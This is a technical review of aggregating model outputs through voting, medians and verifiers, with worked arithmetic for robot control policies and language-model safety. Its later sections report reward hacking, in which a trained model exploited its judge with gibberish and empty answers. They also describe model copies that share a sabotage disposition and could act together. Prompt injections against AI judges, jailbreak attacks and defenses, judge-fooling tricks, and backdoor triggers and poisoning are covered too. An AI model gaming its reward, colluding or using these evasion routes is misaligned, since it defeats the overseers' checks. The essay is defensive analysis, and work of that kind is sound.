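KeyStone raised the success rate in every row, with the largest gains for policies whose results had varied most between repeated runs. But it removed at most 42% of the failures, whereas voting can remove nearly all errors that are rare and independent. Most of the remaining failures probably come from situations where the policy usually chooses badly. Dai and colleagues warn that when most samples are wrong, KeyStone picks from the wrong group and may make the error worse.

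The extra chunks add almost no delay if the robot has a graphics processor to itself, because the policy processes the images and instruction only once and the chunks are small. Dai and colleagues chose the largest number of chunks that kept the delay close to that of a single chunk.

The gain depends heavily on how the distance between actions is measured. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of numbers but not their magnitudes, so it can't distinguish a gentle push from a hard one in the same direction. When Dai and colleagues used it, the gain for GR00T on the WidowX arm fell from 13.3 points to 0.5.

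KeyStone can also fail when the samples are evenly split. It first checks whether the mean of all the samples is close to their medoid, and if so, it treats them as one group and executes that medoid. In the example with two paths on the left, two on the right and one into the post, the mean and the medoid are both at the post, so KeyStone would execute the path into the post. Real samples are rarely so symmetrical, and a separate collision check would remove the danger.

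### Scoring movements with a trained model

A verifier can choose a good movement even when most samples are bad. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to score a proposed action, given the camera image and the instruction. The verifier was trained on 20 million pairs of actions, in which the better action was the one closer to what a human operator had done.

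On a real robot, RoboMonkey samples five actions from the OpenVLA policy. A majority vote decides whether the gripper should be open or closed. RoboMonkey then fits a bell curve to the five proposed movements, draws 16 new candidates from it, and executes the one a verifier scores highest. If some of the original samples pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, many of the new candidates will head toward the obstacle, so safety depends on the verifier rejecting them.

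In 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, RoboMonkey succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. On one task, putting a banana in a yellow basket, OpenVLA always failed because it could not distinguish the two yellow objects. A vote among its samples would probably not have helped.

Choosing actions with a verifier brings back the risk of best-of-N, where one bad sample is chosen if it scores highest. Kwok and colleagues also tested an earlier scorer, V-GPS, and found that its chosen actions moved further from a human operator's once it had more than eight samples to choose from, because a larger set was more likely to contain a bad action that it overrated. RoboMonkey's verifier kept improving up to 64 samples, the most they tested. RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds to produce and score 16 candidates, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

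### Combining predictions over time

KDPE and KeyStone draw all their samples from the same camera images, so a faulty image affects every sample. Predictions made at different times use different images. A policy that plans 16 steps ahead and replans every two steps typically predicts the action for each step seven or eight times. Some robots smooth their movements by executing a weighted average of these predictions, a method called temporal ensembling.

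*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the average with the median of each coordinate. This requires no retraining or extra model calls, and it raises the breakdown point, the share of corrupted inputs at which a rule can be pushed arbitrarily far, from effectively zero to one half. The average's breakdown point is so low because a single corrupted prediction can move it any distance.

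If fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted, the median in each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest clean values. If the median were above every clean value, more than half of all the values would lie below it, but at most half of any set of numbers can lie below its median. By the same argument, the median cannot be below every clean value.

With seven or eight predictions, the median stays within the range of the clean ones even if three are corrupted, however extreme those three are. This guarantee fails once half are corrupted. For example, if the clean predictions are 10 and 11 and the two corrupted ones are both 1,000, the median is 505.5.

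Jiang tested the median in simulation by corrupting the camera images for several consecutive planning rounds in every seven. In some tests, an attacker altered the images slightly to disrupt the policy. In others, the images were blank, as can happen when a camera stops responding.

| Task and type of corruption | Rounds corrupted, out of 7 | Success with average | Success with median |
|---|---|---|---|
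| Can into bin, altered images | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| Can into bin, altered images | 3 | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Nut onto peg, altered images | 4 | 41% | 60% |
| Can into bin, blank images | 2 | 51% | 69% |
| Can into bin, blank images | 3 | 12% | 18.5% |
| Can into bin, blank images | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Across 25 combinations of task, settings and amount of corruption by an attacker, the median never had a lower success rate than the average, and its rate was significantly higher in 15. Without corruption, the two did not differ significantly.

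Jiang also checked the guarantee directly. In 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the average left it in 81–93% of steps. The proof already guaranteed the median's result, so the check mainly confirms that the program worked correctly. It does not show that every action within the range was safe. With blank images, the policy often proposed a wrong action within the clean range, and the median could not reject it.

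To measure the possible harm within the range, Jiang replaced every corrupted prediction with a value that pushed the median as far as it could go, in the same direction at each step. With three of seven rounds corrupted, the robot still put the can in the bin 88% of the time but got the nut onto the peg only 65%, compared with 98% without corruption.

The guarantee can also make the robot less safe. If a person steps in front of the robot, only the newest predictions reflect this. With a new plan every two steps, the older predictions remain in the majority for the first six steps, so the median stays within their range. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the median.

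### Does it matter that no prediction contained the median action?

Jiang's median combined coordinates from different predictions, as in the post's example. In the can task with two of seven rounds corrupted, the median matched one of the predictions in only 0.03% of the affected time steps. It was usually close to one, though, and the robot still did well. The robot succeeded slightly more often with the medoid than with the median, but the difference was not statistically significant.

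Coordinate medians also seem to work on common benchmarks. In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to output the median of each coordinate directly, and it completed 99.3% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. These results are reassuring for tasks with one main way of moving, but they are weak evidence about tasks where a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

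Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, tried to avoid mixing different ways of moving. Their program splits the predictions for a time step into those that resemble the newest one and those that do not, then executes the average of the larger group. But predictions that differ from the newest one may also differ from each other. If the newest prediction goes over the post while two older ones go left and two go right, the larger group is the four older predictions, and their average hits the post.

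### Errors that shift every prediction

No median or medoid can remove an error that moves all the predictions by the same amount. Suppose three predictions place the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm, and a fault adds 5 cm to each. They become 15, 16 and 17 cm, and the median moves from 11 to 16. In general, if g is the average, the median or the medoid, and b is the common shift, then

g(x₁ + b, …, xₙ + b) = g(x₁, …, xₙ) + b

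The shift is also invisible to any alarm that looks only at disagreement, because the differences between predictions do not change:

(xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ

Jiang proves this for every measure of disagreement that doesn't change when all predictions shift by the same amount. A camera knocked out of position could cause a nearly uniform shift, as could a printed pattern that an attacker leaves in view.

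Jiang simulated such a pattern. The average and the median both succeeded 19% of the time, and their results differed in only three of 200 episodes. A stronger version of the pattern lowered the success rate to 4%, yet one disagreement alarm never went off and the other did in only 2% of episodes. When Jiang instead altered each image separately, the policy also failed, but its predictions disagreed and both alarms went off in 98% of episodes on the can task.

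Detecting a common shift requires something outside the predictions to compare them with. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined a disagreement alarm with one that measures how far the policy's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. They tested both on real robots, using a score that reaches 1 when an alarm catches every failure without false alarms. With the X-VLA policy, the disagreement alarm scored 0.97 on a task with cups and 0.83 on one with a drawer, while the internal-activity alarm scored 0.78 and 0.90. Raising an alarm when either one went off scored above 0.9 on both tasks. They did not test a deliberate common shift, but the internal-activity alarm could in principle detect one.

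### When agreement does not mean obedience

Taking the consensus of a policy's actions across several wordings of the same instruction might seem safer than relying on one wording. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated tasks with an OpenVLA policy whose final training used only one wording per task.

| Instructions given to OpenVLA | Action executed | Success |
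|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Single most likely action | 85.6% |
| Training wording | Medoid of four random samples | 86.4% |
| Training wording and three rewordings | Medoid of the four actions | 68.8% |
| One rewording | Single most likely action | 47.6% |
| One rewording | Medoid of four random samples | 58.0% |
| Three rewordings | Medoid of the three actions | 53.2% |

Using the medoid recovered only a small part of what rewording cost. To explain why, Li and colleagues write the action for wording k as a + bₖ + eₖ, where a is a correct action, bₖ is the error that the wording always causes, and eₖ is random noise that averages to zero. If the noise is independent and has variance v, the expected squared error of the average of K actions is

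‖(b₁ + … + b_K)/K‖² + v/K

More samples shrink the second term, but the first shrinks only if errors caused by different wordings cancel out. The medoid results suggest they mostly did not.

Training worked much better. After about an hour of further training on reworded instructions, OpenVLA succeeded 83.6% of the time when given reworded instructions. Taking a consensus across wordings after this training did no harm but had no measurable benefit.

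Agreement across rewordings can also mean that a policy is ignoring the instruction. Li and colleagues gave a stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction for a different task while leaving the scene unchanged. In one set of object-fetching tasks, it still fetched the original task's object 96% of the time. It had learned to recognize the task from the scene. Rewording the instruction would hardly change such a policy's proposed actions, so they would agree even when they were not what the user had asked for. An operator can check for this by giving the robot a different instruction in the same scene and seeing whether its movement changes.

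## What new openings does aggregation give an attacker?

Voting works best when samples don't fail together, so an attacker will try to make them fail at the same time. Aggregation also adds parts to attack, namely more models, often from more suppliers, and a judge or program that decides the result. How much each opening matters depends largely on the aggregation rule.

### How many members must an attacker corrupt?

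Suppose n models vote on whether to release an output, release requires k approvals, and an attacker fully controls some of the models. If the other models always vote correctly, the attacker needs to control k models to release a bad output and n − k + 1 to block a good one. Raising k therefore makes it harder for the attacker to release bad outputs but easier to block good ones.

The table shows how this works for five members. The last column is for the case where no member is corrupt and each independently approves a bad output 1% of the time.

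| Rule | Corrupt members needed to release a bad output | Corrupt members needed to block a good output | Average number of tries before a bad output passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Any one of five accepts | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Majority of five | 3 | 3 | 100,000 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 20 million |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | 10 billion |

Honest members also make mistakes, so an attacker may need to corrupt fewer members than the vote requires. With one corrupt member in a five-member majority vote, a bad output passes if two of the other four approve it by mistake. At a 1% error rate, this happens about 0.06% of the time, sixty times as often as with five honest members. With two corrupt members, it happens 3% of the time, so the operator would be safer using one honest model alone. Requiring unanimity reduces the rate with one corrupt member to one in 100 million,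 but that member can then block every output.

When the outputs being combined are numbers, one corrupt member can shift the average by any amount. The median stays within the range of the uncorrupted members' outputs as long as fewer than half the members are corrupt, as in Jiang's robot tests.

The number of independent suppliers matters more than the number of models. If three of the five members come from one company, or from three companies that used the same base model, a single compromise can give the attacker a majority. Screening members for hidden triggers is also hard. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a 2023 competition in which participants received a model with planted triggers and a list of the malicious outputs, and had to find the triggers. Maloyan's best run found phrases that reproduced the outputs almost perfectly,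 but these phrases scored only 0.17 for similarity to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences.

### One input that misleads every member

An attacker who controls only text that the models read, such as a web page or an email, can still make them vote for a bad output. If the text misleads all of them, every counting rule fails. Requiring unanimity still blocks the output if at least one model isn't misled, and a majority vote blocks it if most aren't.

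Maloyan attacked AI judges with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model is supposed to assess. An attack counted as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or changed its verdict. The strongest kind of attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus. Among open models, 50.5–62.6% of attacks designed for one model also worked on another.

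Committees of different models did much better. The attack's success rate fell to 39.4% with three members, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. In preliminary tests, committees from a single model family helped far less.

These results are better than voting theory would predict. Maloyan lists attack success rates of 42.9% to 73.8% for five judges. If those five voted as a committee and failed independently, the attack would mislead the majority about 66% of the time. The results are probably better because the attacker had tuned each text against one judge, and the text worked less well on the others. An attacker who could test texts against the whole committee would probably succeed more often than 27% of the time.

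### Voting over randomly altered copies

Aggregation can also defend against misleading inputs if the attack depends on details that random changes destroy. The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and output the most common label.

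Suppose there are two possible labels and a share p of the noisy copies gets label A. If an attacker shifts the original image by a distance d, its noisy copies still overlap heavily with the old ones. The share that gets label A therefore cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two labels, the guaranteed radius is

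R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the share for the most common label and p_B the share for the runner-up. With two labels, σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

No attack within that radius can change the vote. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The guarantee applies to any classifier, and researchers are still trying to make it more efficient, as in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

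### From images to jailbreaks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea against jailbreaks. It mainly targets attacks that append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. SmoothLLM randomly changes some characters in each of N copies of the prompt, and a judge labels the response to each copy as harmful or not. The system then returns a response whose label matches the majority. Changing 10% of the characters in the gibberish could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

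If α is the chance that one altered copy gets a harmless response, the usual majority formula gives the defense's chance of success, with ties counted as successes. With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time if α is 80%, but only 37% if α is 40%.

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the gibberish have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. In their tests on two small models, the attack's success rate declined gradually as more characters changed. One of their fitted curves still gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes and levels off near 4%. They therefore assume only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, which gives a weaker but more realistic guarantee.

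Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a condition on α for any defense of this kind. The condition requires α to be at least 89% for a 95% chance of success with ten copies. They call the bound tight, but the exact majority formula requires an α of only about 70%.

Their measurements show how much weaker SmoothLLM is against PAIR, an attack that uses fluent text. The adapted version of PAIR attacks the defended system directly. The last two columns show how often the models followed harmless instructions correctly.

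| Model | PAIR succeeds, no defense | PAIR succeeds, SmoothLLM | Adapted PAIR succeeds, SmoothLLM | Instructions followed, no defense | Instructions followed, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 52% | 60% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12% | 6% | 8% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 24% | 28% | 61.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% | 63.2% | 44.0% |

Adapting the attack helped only a little, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports no gain from adapting the gibberish attacks. The larger problem is that random typos cut the models' ability to follow instructions by a third to a half. Lin and colleagues' own method rewrites each altered copy into normal text before the model reads it. Against this method, the adapted attack succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-3.5, and the model still followed 61.2% of instructions.

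In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a majority vote over many copies of a prompt, each with a random part hidden from the model. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 20, and an attacker changes two. About 36% of the copies will contain at least one changed token. In the worst case, the attacker flips the result for all of these copies, so the majority is certain to hold only if more than 86% of the copies agreed beforehand. With three changed tokens, more than 99% must have agreed, and with four no guarantee is possible. Cheng and colleagues state a weaker condition that would certify a 51% majority against two changes, even though the attacker could overturn it. Their measured results do not depend on this condition. On Llama-3, the success rate of attacks that optimize the prompt's tokens fell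 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

A fluent jailbreak has no fragile part for random changes to destroy. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 published fluent jailbreaks, mostly role-play and invented scenarios, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. For Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 38%, perhaps because SmoothLLM's random typos disrupted the model's refusals more than the attack. But this was the largest increase in 30 comparisons and could be due to chance.

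Voting over reworded copies did no better, at 16.0%. This counts against the hope that such a vote would reject harmful answers. It may reject those caused by an unlucky choice of words, but a faithful rewording of a deceptive story is still deceptive. The choice of model mattered far more, since four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any defense.

### What a majority theorem can promise

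Maloyan proves a similar guarantee for a committee with an odd number of different models. If more than half of the models give the same verdict on an input and keep it on every altered version in a given set, the committee's verdict cannot change, because those models always form a majority.

The models must be stable and also agree on a verdict. If two of five always vote "safe" and two always vote "unsafe", those four are stable, but an attacker who can sway the fifth decides the outcome of every vote. The theorem also doesn't require the shared verdict to be correct.

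An operator can rarely check every altered version of an input, so Maloyan adds a probabilistic result. The ordinary majority formula gives the committee's chance of being correct and stable on a random input, provided that each model's chance is above one half and the models are independent. If each model has an 80% chance, a committee of five has a 94% chance. The independence assumption is the weak point, as it is with accidental errors. The theorem also covers only small changes to an input, and Maloyan notes that the prompt injections in the committee tests were not small.

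### Attacking the judge or the vote count

An attacker who controls the component that counts the votes can choose the result under any voting rule. An attacker without that control can still exploit how the component classifies answers. SmoothLLM, for example, uses N copies of the prompt but usually one judge. If the judge misclassifies a harmful response as harmless, the system may return it to the user.

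Judges can be easy to mislead. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial patterns with no real reasoning could make judges approve an answer, even when they had the correct one for comparison. Larger judges weren't necessarily more robust, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt significantly reduced false approvals. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attacks in which the attacker controls one candidate answer and knows nothing about the others. It also describes attacks that insert extra characters inside words, which changes how a judge splits them into tokens and makes harmful content harder to recognize.

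A simple vote counter that accepts only a fixed format gives an attacker fewer openings. It should reject malformed votes instead of guessing what they mean. Digital signatures can prevent anyone from forging or altering votes on their way to the counter. Maloyan built a system that signs the tool calls of AI agents, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Together with other defenses, it reduced average attack success from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 test scenarios. But signatures can't help when the input misleads an honest member into signing the wrong vote.

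### Forcing the system to abstain

One corrupt member can stop the system from ever acting if the rule is unanimity, while blocking a five-member majority rule takes three. Consensus sampling has the same weakness as unanimity when the operator assumes that only one model is safe. Kalai and colleagues note that the risk bound still holds in that case, but an adversary can force the system to abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* points out that the limit on abstention no longer applies once the safe models are no longer a majority.

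An attacker may not need to corrupt any member if an ambiguous input can split the votes of uncorrupted members. A split can also raise the operator's costs by requiring more samples. If a system samples until one answer leads by k votes, an even split takes k² votes on average, so a required lead of three takes nine votes instead of the usual three or so. A cap on samples limits those costs but lets the attacker force the system to abstain.

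If the system falls back on a single model after abstaining, an attacker can cause a disagreement and then needs to mislead only that model. If it asks a human instead, frequent disagreements may leave the reviewer unable to examine each one carefully. The fallback should be at least as strict as the vote, and the system should raise an alarm when inputs from one source repeatedly cause disagreement.

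### Repeating a request until a bad output passes

An attacker who can send unlimited requests needs only one success. If each sample has a 1% chance of failure, an attacker who sends 100 requests to a single model has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. Against a majority vote of five samples, the same chance takes about 100,000 requests, which would be easy to notice from one account but harder to spot across thousands of accounts.

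Rewording the request can be much faster than repeating it. The most effective rewording in the tests by Angell and colleagues drew a harmful answer 28% of the time. At that rate, a majority vote over five independent samples would return a harmful answer about 14% of the time, so the attacker would need about seven requests on average. Operators should therefore limit similar requests as well as identical ones.

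When checkers reject a proposal, some systems automatically draw a new one, which gives a persistent source of bad proposals another chance to get one accepted. A limit on redraws reduces this risk, and a long series of rejections is itself a reason to stop.

### Training a model against a panel

Ordinary training can find the same weaknesses without an attacker. Developers often train a language model to produce outputs that a second model, called a reward model or judge, scores highly. They can combine several reward models to make the scoring harder to exploit, but training can still find outputs that all of them overrate.

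Suppose a panel of judges approves one bad output in a million by chance, and one bad output in 10,000 has a flaw that none of the judges can detect. Then about 99% of the bad outputs the panel approves have the hidden flaw. Training that rewards approved outputs will teach the model to produce this flaw more often.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) shows how far a model can go in exploiting a single judge. It trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded every answer the judge approved. By step 167, the model was producing gibberish. The judge approved one such response, apparently after inventing the answer it was supposed to find there. From step 169, the model began to return empty answers, which also earned full reward. Using a judge hardened against such tricks reduced false approvals by 94%, from an average of 655 per training run to 42. In one run, the few remaining false approvals were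 for coherent but incorrect solutions, which are harder to notice than gibberish.

A panel would probably delay this, but the experiment does not show for how long. Using the median or lowest score instead of the average at least keeps one fooled judge from outweighing the others. Developers can also keep a separate check out of training. If the panel's scores keep rising while the scores on that check fall, the model has probably started to exploit the panel.

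Best-of-N selection creates the same pressure even without further training, because each extra output is another chance to find the panel's blind spot.

### Flaws that all copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights, so a trigger planted in one works on all of them. If the trigger appears in an input and works every time, the failure rate on that input rises from nearly 0 to 1, and even requiring unanimous agreement doesn't prevent the failure. Ordinary tests would show excellent agreement and almost no failures because they don't contain the trigger.

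The same applies to a bad disposition that nobody planted, such as a tendency to sabotage a certain kind of task. If each copy acts on it at random 1% of the time, a majority vote will nearly always stop it. But if the copies act on it only when they recognize a particular situation, they will tend to act together without communicating, because they all read the same input and respond to it in the same way.

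The obvious remedy is to combine models with separate origins. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) studies an approach that divides the training data among many models and has them vote on each token. Suppose 50 models choose between two tokens and vote 35 to 15. Each poisoned training example reaches only one model, so it can switch at most one vote. Nine poisoned examples, whatever they contain, can only narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the outcome unchanged. This guarantee no longer holds if the models share anything else that an attacker can tamper with. For example, if all 50 started from the same pretrained model, a trigger hidden in it could switch every vote at once.

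## What does aggregation cost, and how can a very low failure rate be checked?

Drawing five samples instead of one takes up to five times the computation. Delay grows more slowly, because the samples can run in parallel. If 5% of responses take more than a minute, a system that waits for all five takes more than a minute 23% of the time. If it acts as soon as three agree, and the samples usually agree, it takes that long about 0.1% of the time.

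When the system abstains, it either loses the value of the withheld answer or requires paying a person to answer instead. If 2% of requests go to a reviewer who charges $5 per request, abstention adds 10 cents to the average cost of a request, which may be more than the total cost of the samples.

Voting also discards rare good answers as well as rare bad ones. Suppose a model finds a much better solution to a problem in 10% of its samples. A majority vote over five samples returns that solution less than 1% of the time, although at least one of the five contains it 41% of the time. This loss hardly matters when an agent is deciding whether to delete files, but it could matter a lot in research.

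### Falling returns and early stopping

In the original work on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's score on HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several documents, from 28.9 to 33.8. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 250 HotpotQA questions. Taking 20 samples used about 20 times as many tokens and raised the score by only 0.4 points, or one question. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

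On the MATH-500 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Going from one sample to fifteen cut the error rate by four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, which would be a large gain if each error were a disaster. Loo considers the improvement not worth the extra samples, and that is probably right for average accuracy. The proportions are uncertain because they come from at most ten errors with one sample and two with fifteen.

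A system can save samples by stopping as soon as three of five agree, which always gives the same result as drawing all five. If 1% of samples fail, this takes 3.03 samples on average. Larger savings require stopping before the result is certain. Loo cites a 2023 method, Adaptive-Consistency, that stops once the answers converge. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. A 2024 method saved about 70% of samples with a similarly small loss.

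A 0.1% loss of accuracy is negligible on an exam, but it could mean one extra failure in a thousand, which is a thousand times what a target of one in a million allows. For dangerous actions, the operator should therefore derive the stopping rule from the target failure rate, as with the lead of k votes described earlier. Early stopping also draws the fewest samples on the worst inputs, because the vote ends almost at once when every sample makes the same mistake.

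### When is another sample worth its price?

Let R(n) be the chance of a catastrophic output after a vote among n samples, H the harm it would do, and c the cost of a sample, including any delay. Two more samples are worth drawing if

[R(n) − R(n + 2)] × H > 2c

Suppose a sample costs 1 cent and fails 1% of the time. If a bad chat answer does about $1 of harm, going from one sample to three avoids 0.97 cents of expected harm but adds 2 cents in cost, so one sample is enough. Shared failures would make the extra samples even less worthwhile.

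Now suppose the output is an irreversible action that would do $1 million of harm if wrong. The table compares two cases in which a single sample fails about 1% of the time. In the first, all failures are independent. In the second, every sample fails on the same 0.1% of inputs, and each sample has an independent 0.9% chance of failing on any other input.

| Change in number of samples | Harm avoided, independent failures | Harm avoided, with shared failures | Extra cost |
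|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $9,702 | $8,750 | $0.02 |
| 3 to 5 | $288 | $234 | $0.02 |
| 5 to 7 | $9.51 | $6.96 | $0.02 |
| 7 to 9 | $0.33 | $0.22 | $0.02 |
| 9 to 11 | $0.012 | $0.007 | $0.02 |
| Expected harm left after 9 | $0.012 | $1,000 | |

The operator should stop at nine samples in both cases. The value of H matters little, since a tenfold increase in H would only raise the number to eleven when failures are independent. But nine samples leave about a cent of expected harm per action in one case and $1,000 in the other, so the operator must also decide before acting whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

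### What else could the money buy?

More samples cannot reduce the $1,000 of expected harm per action from shared failures, but other safeguards might. A human reviewer who charges $50 and catches half of these failures would avoid $500 of that harm. The reviewer would have to see every irreversible action, because the samples agree on shared failures and a system that refers only disagreements would never send those failures for review.

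A verifier that catches 90% of the shared failures would save $900. If it also blocks 5% of good actions, it is worth using only when each mistaken block costs less than about $18,000.

A model that halved the shared failures would be worth up to $500 more per action. But a more capable model does not necessarily have fewer shared failures. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

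When failures are independent, it is hard for a better model to match extra samples at the same price. Three samples lower the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%, so a model that costs three times as much would have to fail no more than 0.03% of the time to match them. For the chat answer, the total expected harm is only 1 cent, so a human reviewer would cost more than the harm they could prevent. A model that fails half as often would be worth at most half a cent more per answer.

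### Why a tiny failure rate is hard to demonstrate

These comparisons depend on how common shared failures are, and testing can rarely establish this when they are very rare. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If each trial independently fails with a small probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, an operator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Each trial of a five-sample vote takes five model calls.

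| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Samples, majority of five | Cost at 1 cent per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | $150 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | $150,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 15 billion | $150 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for one in a million from about 3 million to 4.7 million.

The bound also requires the trials to resemble real use and the grader to detect every failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an agent's trials may not be independent, because one task can affect the next through memory or tools. The unit used to measure failure also matters. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability of failure per task from the rate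 of failures over time and from their expected severity. If an agent issues a thousand commands a day and one command in a million is disastrous, that agent causes a disaster about once every three years, but a company running ten thousand such agents would have about ten disasters a day.

Testing the members of a group separately and multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which they all fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose three models each pass 3,000 trials, so that each probably fails less than once in a thousand. Multiplying gives one in a billion, which would take three billion trials to demonstrate directly. But all three could fail together as often as once in a thousand trials if their failures are not independent.

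Multiplying single-run success rates can give a very wrong estimate when runs are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test of retail tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single run and succeeded on all eight runs 25% of the time. If every run had an independent 61% chance of success, whatever the task, all eight would have succeeded only 2% of the time. The agent tended to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

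Multiplying failure rates is valid for samples from one model on a fixed input. But the operator then needs to know the failure rate for each input, which may be far too low to show up in an ordinary test.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Safety tests often take one sample per prompt, which misses occasional harmful answers. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) took up to five samples per prompt from several very small models. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with the number of samples, with most of the increase between one and three. They conclude that about three samples reveal most of the observable harm. This conclusion applies only to harm common enough to observe with five samples, because three samples have a 0.3% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

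The method that Angell and colleagues used, sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, is called importance sampling. They made the model unsafe by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of writing answer x and q(x) the altered model's. From k answers by the altered model, the estimated chance of harm is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

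where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as only a thousandth of one.

These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a rate of about one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so it cannot confirm much lower estimates, such as the one in eight million for the question about xenophobic attitudes. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have.

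Other methods search for the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in several school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models on these versions, usually taking a majority vote of 16 or more samples. On one problem, the failure rates with 16 votes were 0.025% to 0.061%, depending on the model.

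The remaining failures clustered on a few inputs. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7, which the model multiplied incorrectly. More votes made the clustering stronger, because voting removed random errors and left systematic ones.

Kim and colleagues used this clustering to save computation. Their program records which names and numbers appear in failures, tests those more often, and reweights the results. In the best case, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many trials for the same precision. In all other cases the saving was less than twentyfold, and in some there was almost none. The method also can't start until a failure has been found. When a model had no failures in a million trials, they could only give an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, using a stricter 99% confidence interval.

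A third approach reaches a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. A program might find the length that a tenth of the answers exceed, generate more prompts like the ones that produced those longer answers, and repeat. After three such stages, it reaches a length that answers exceed with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

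The method took as few as 200 model calls and worked without access to the weights, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not predict failure rates in everyday use. The method also needs a graded measure such as length, and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent deletes a database, may have no obvious intermediate stages.

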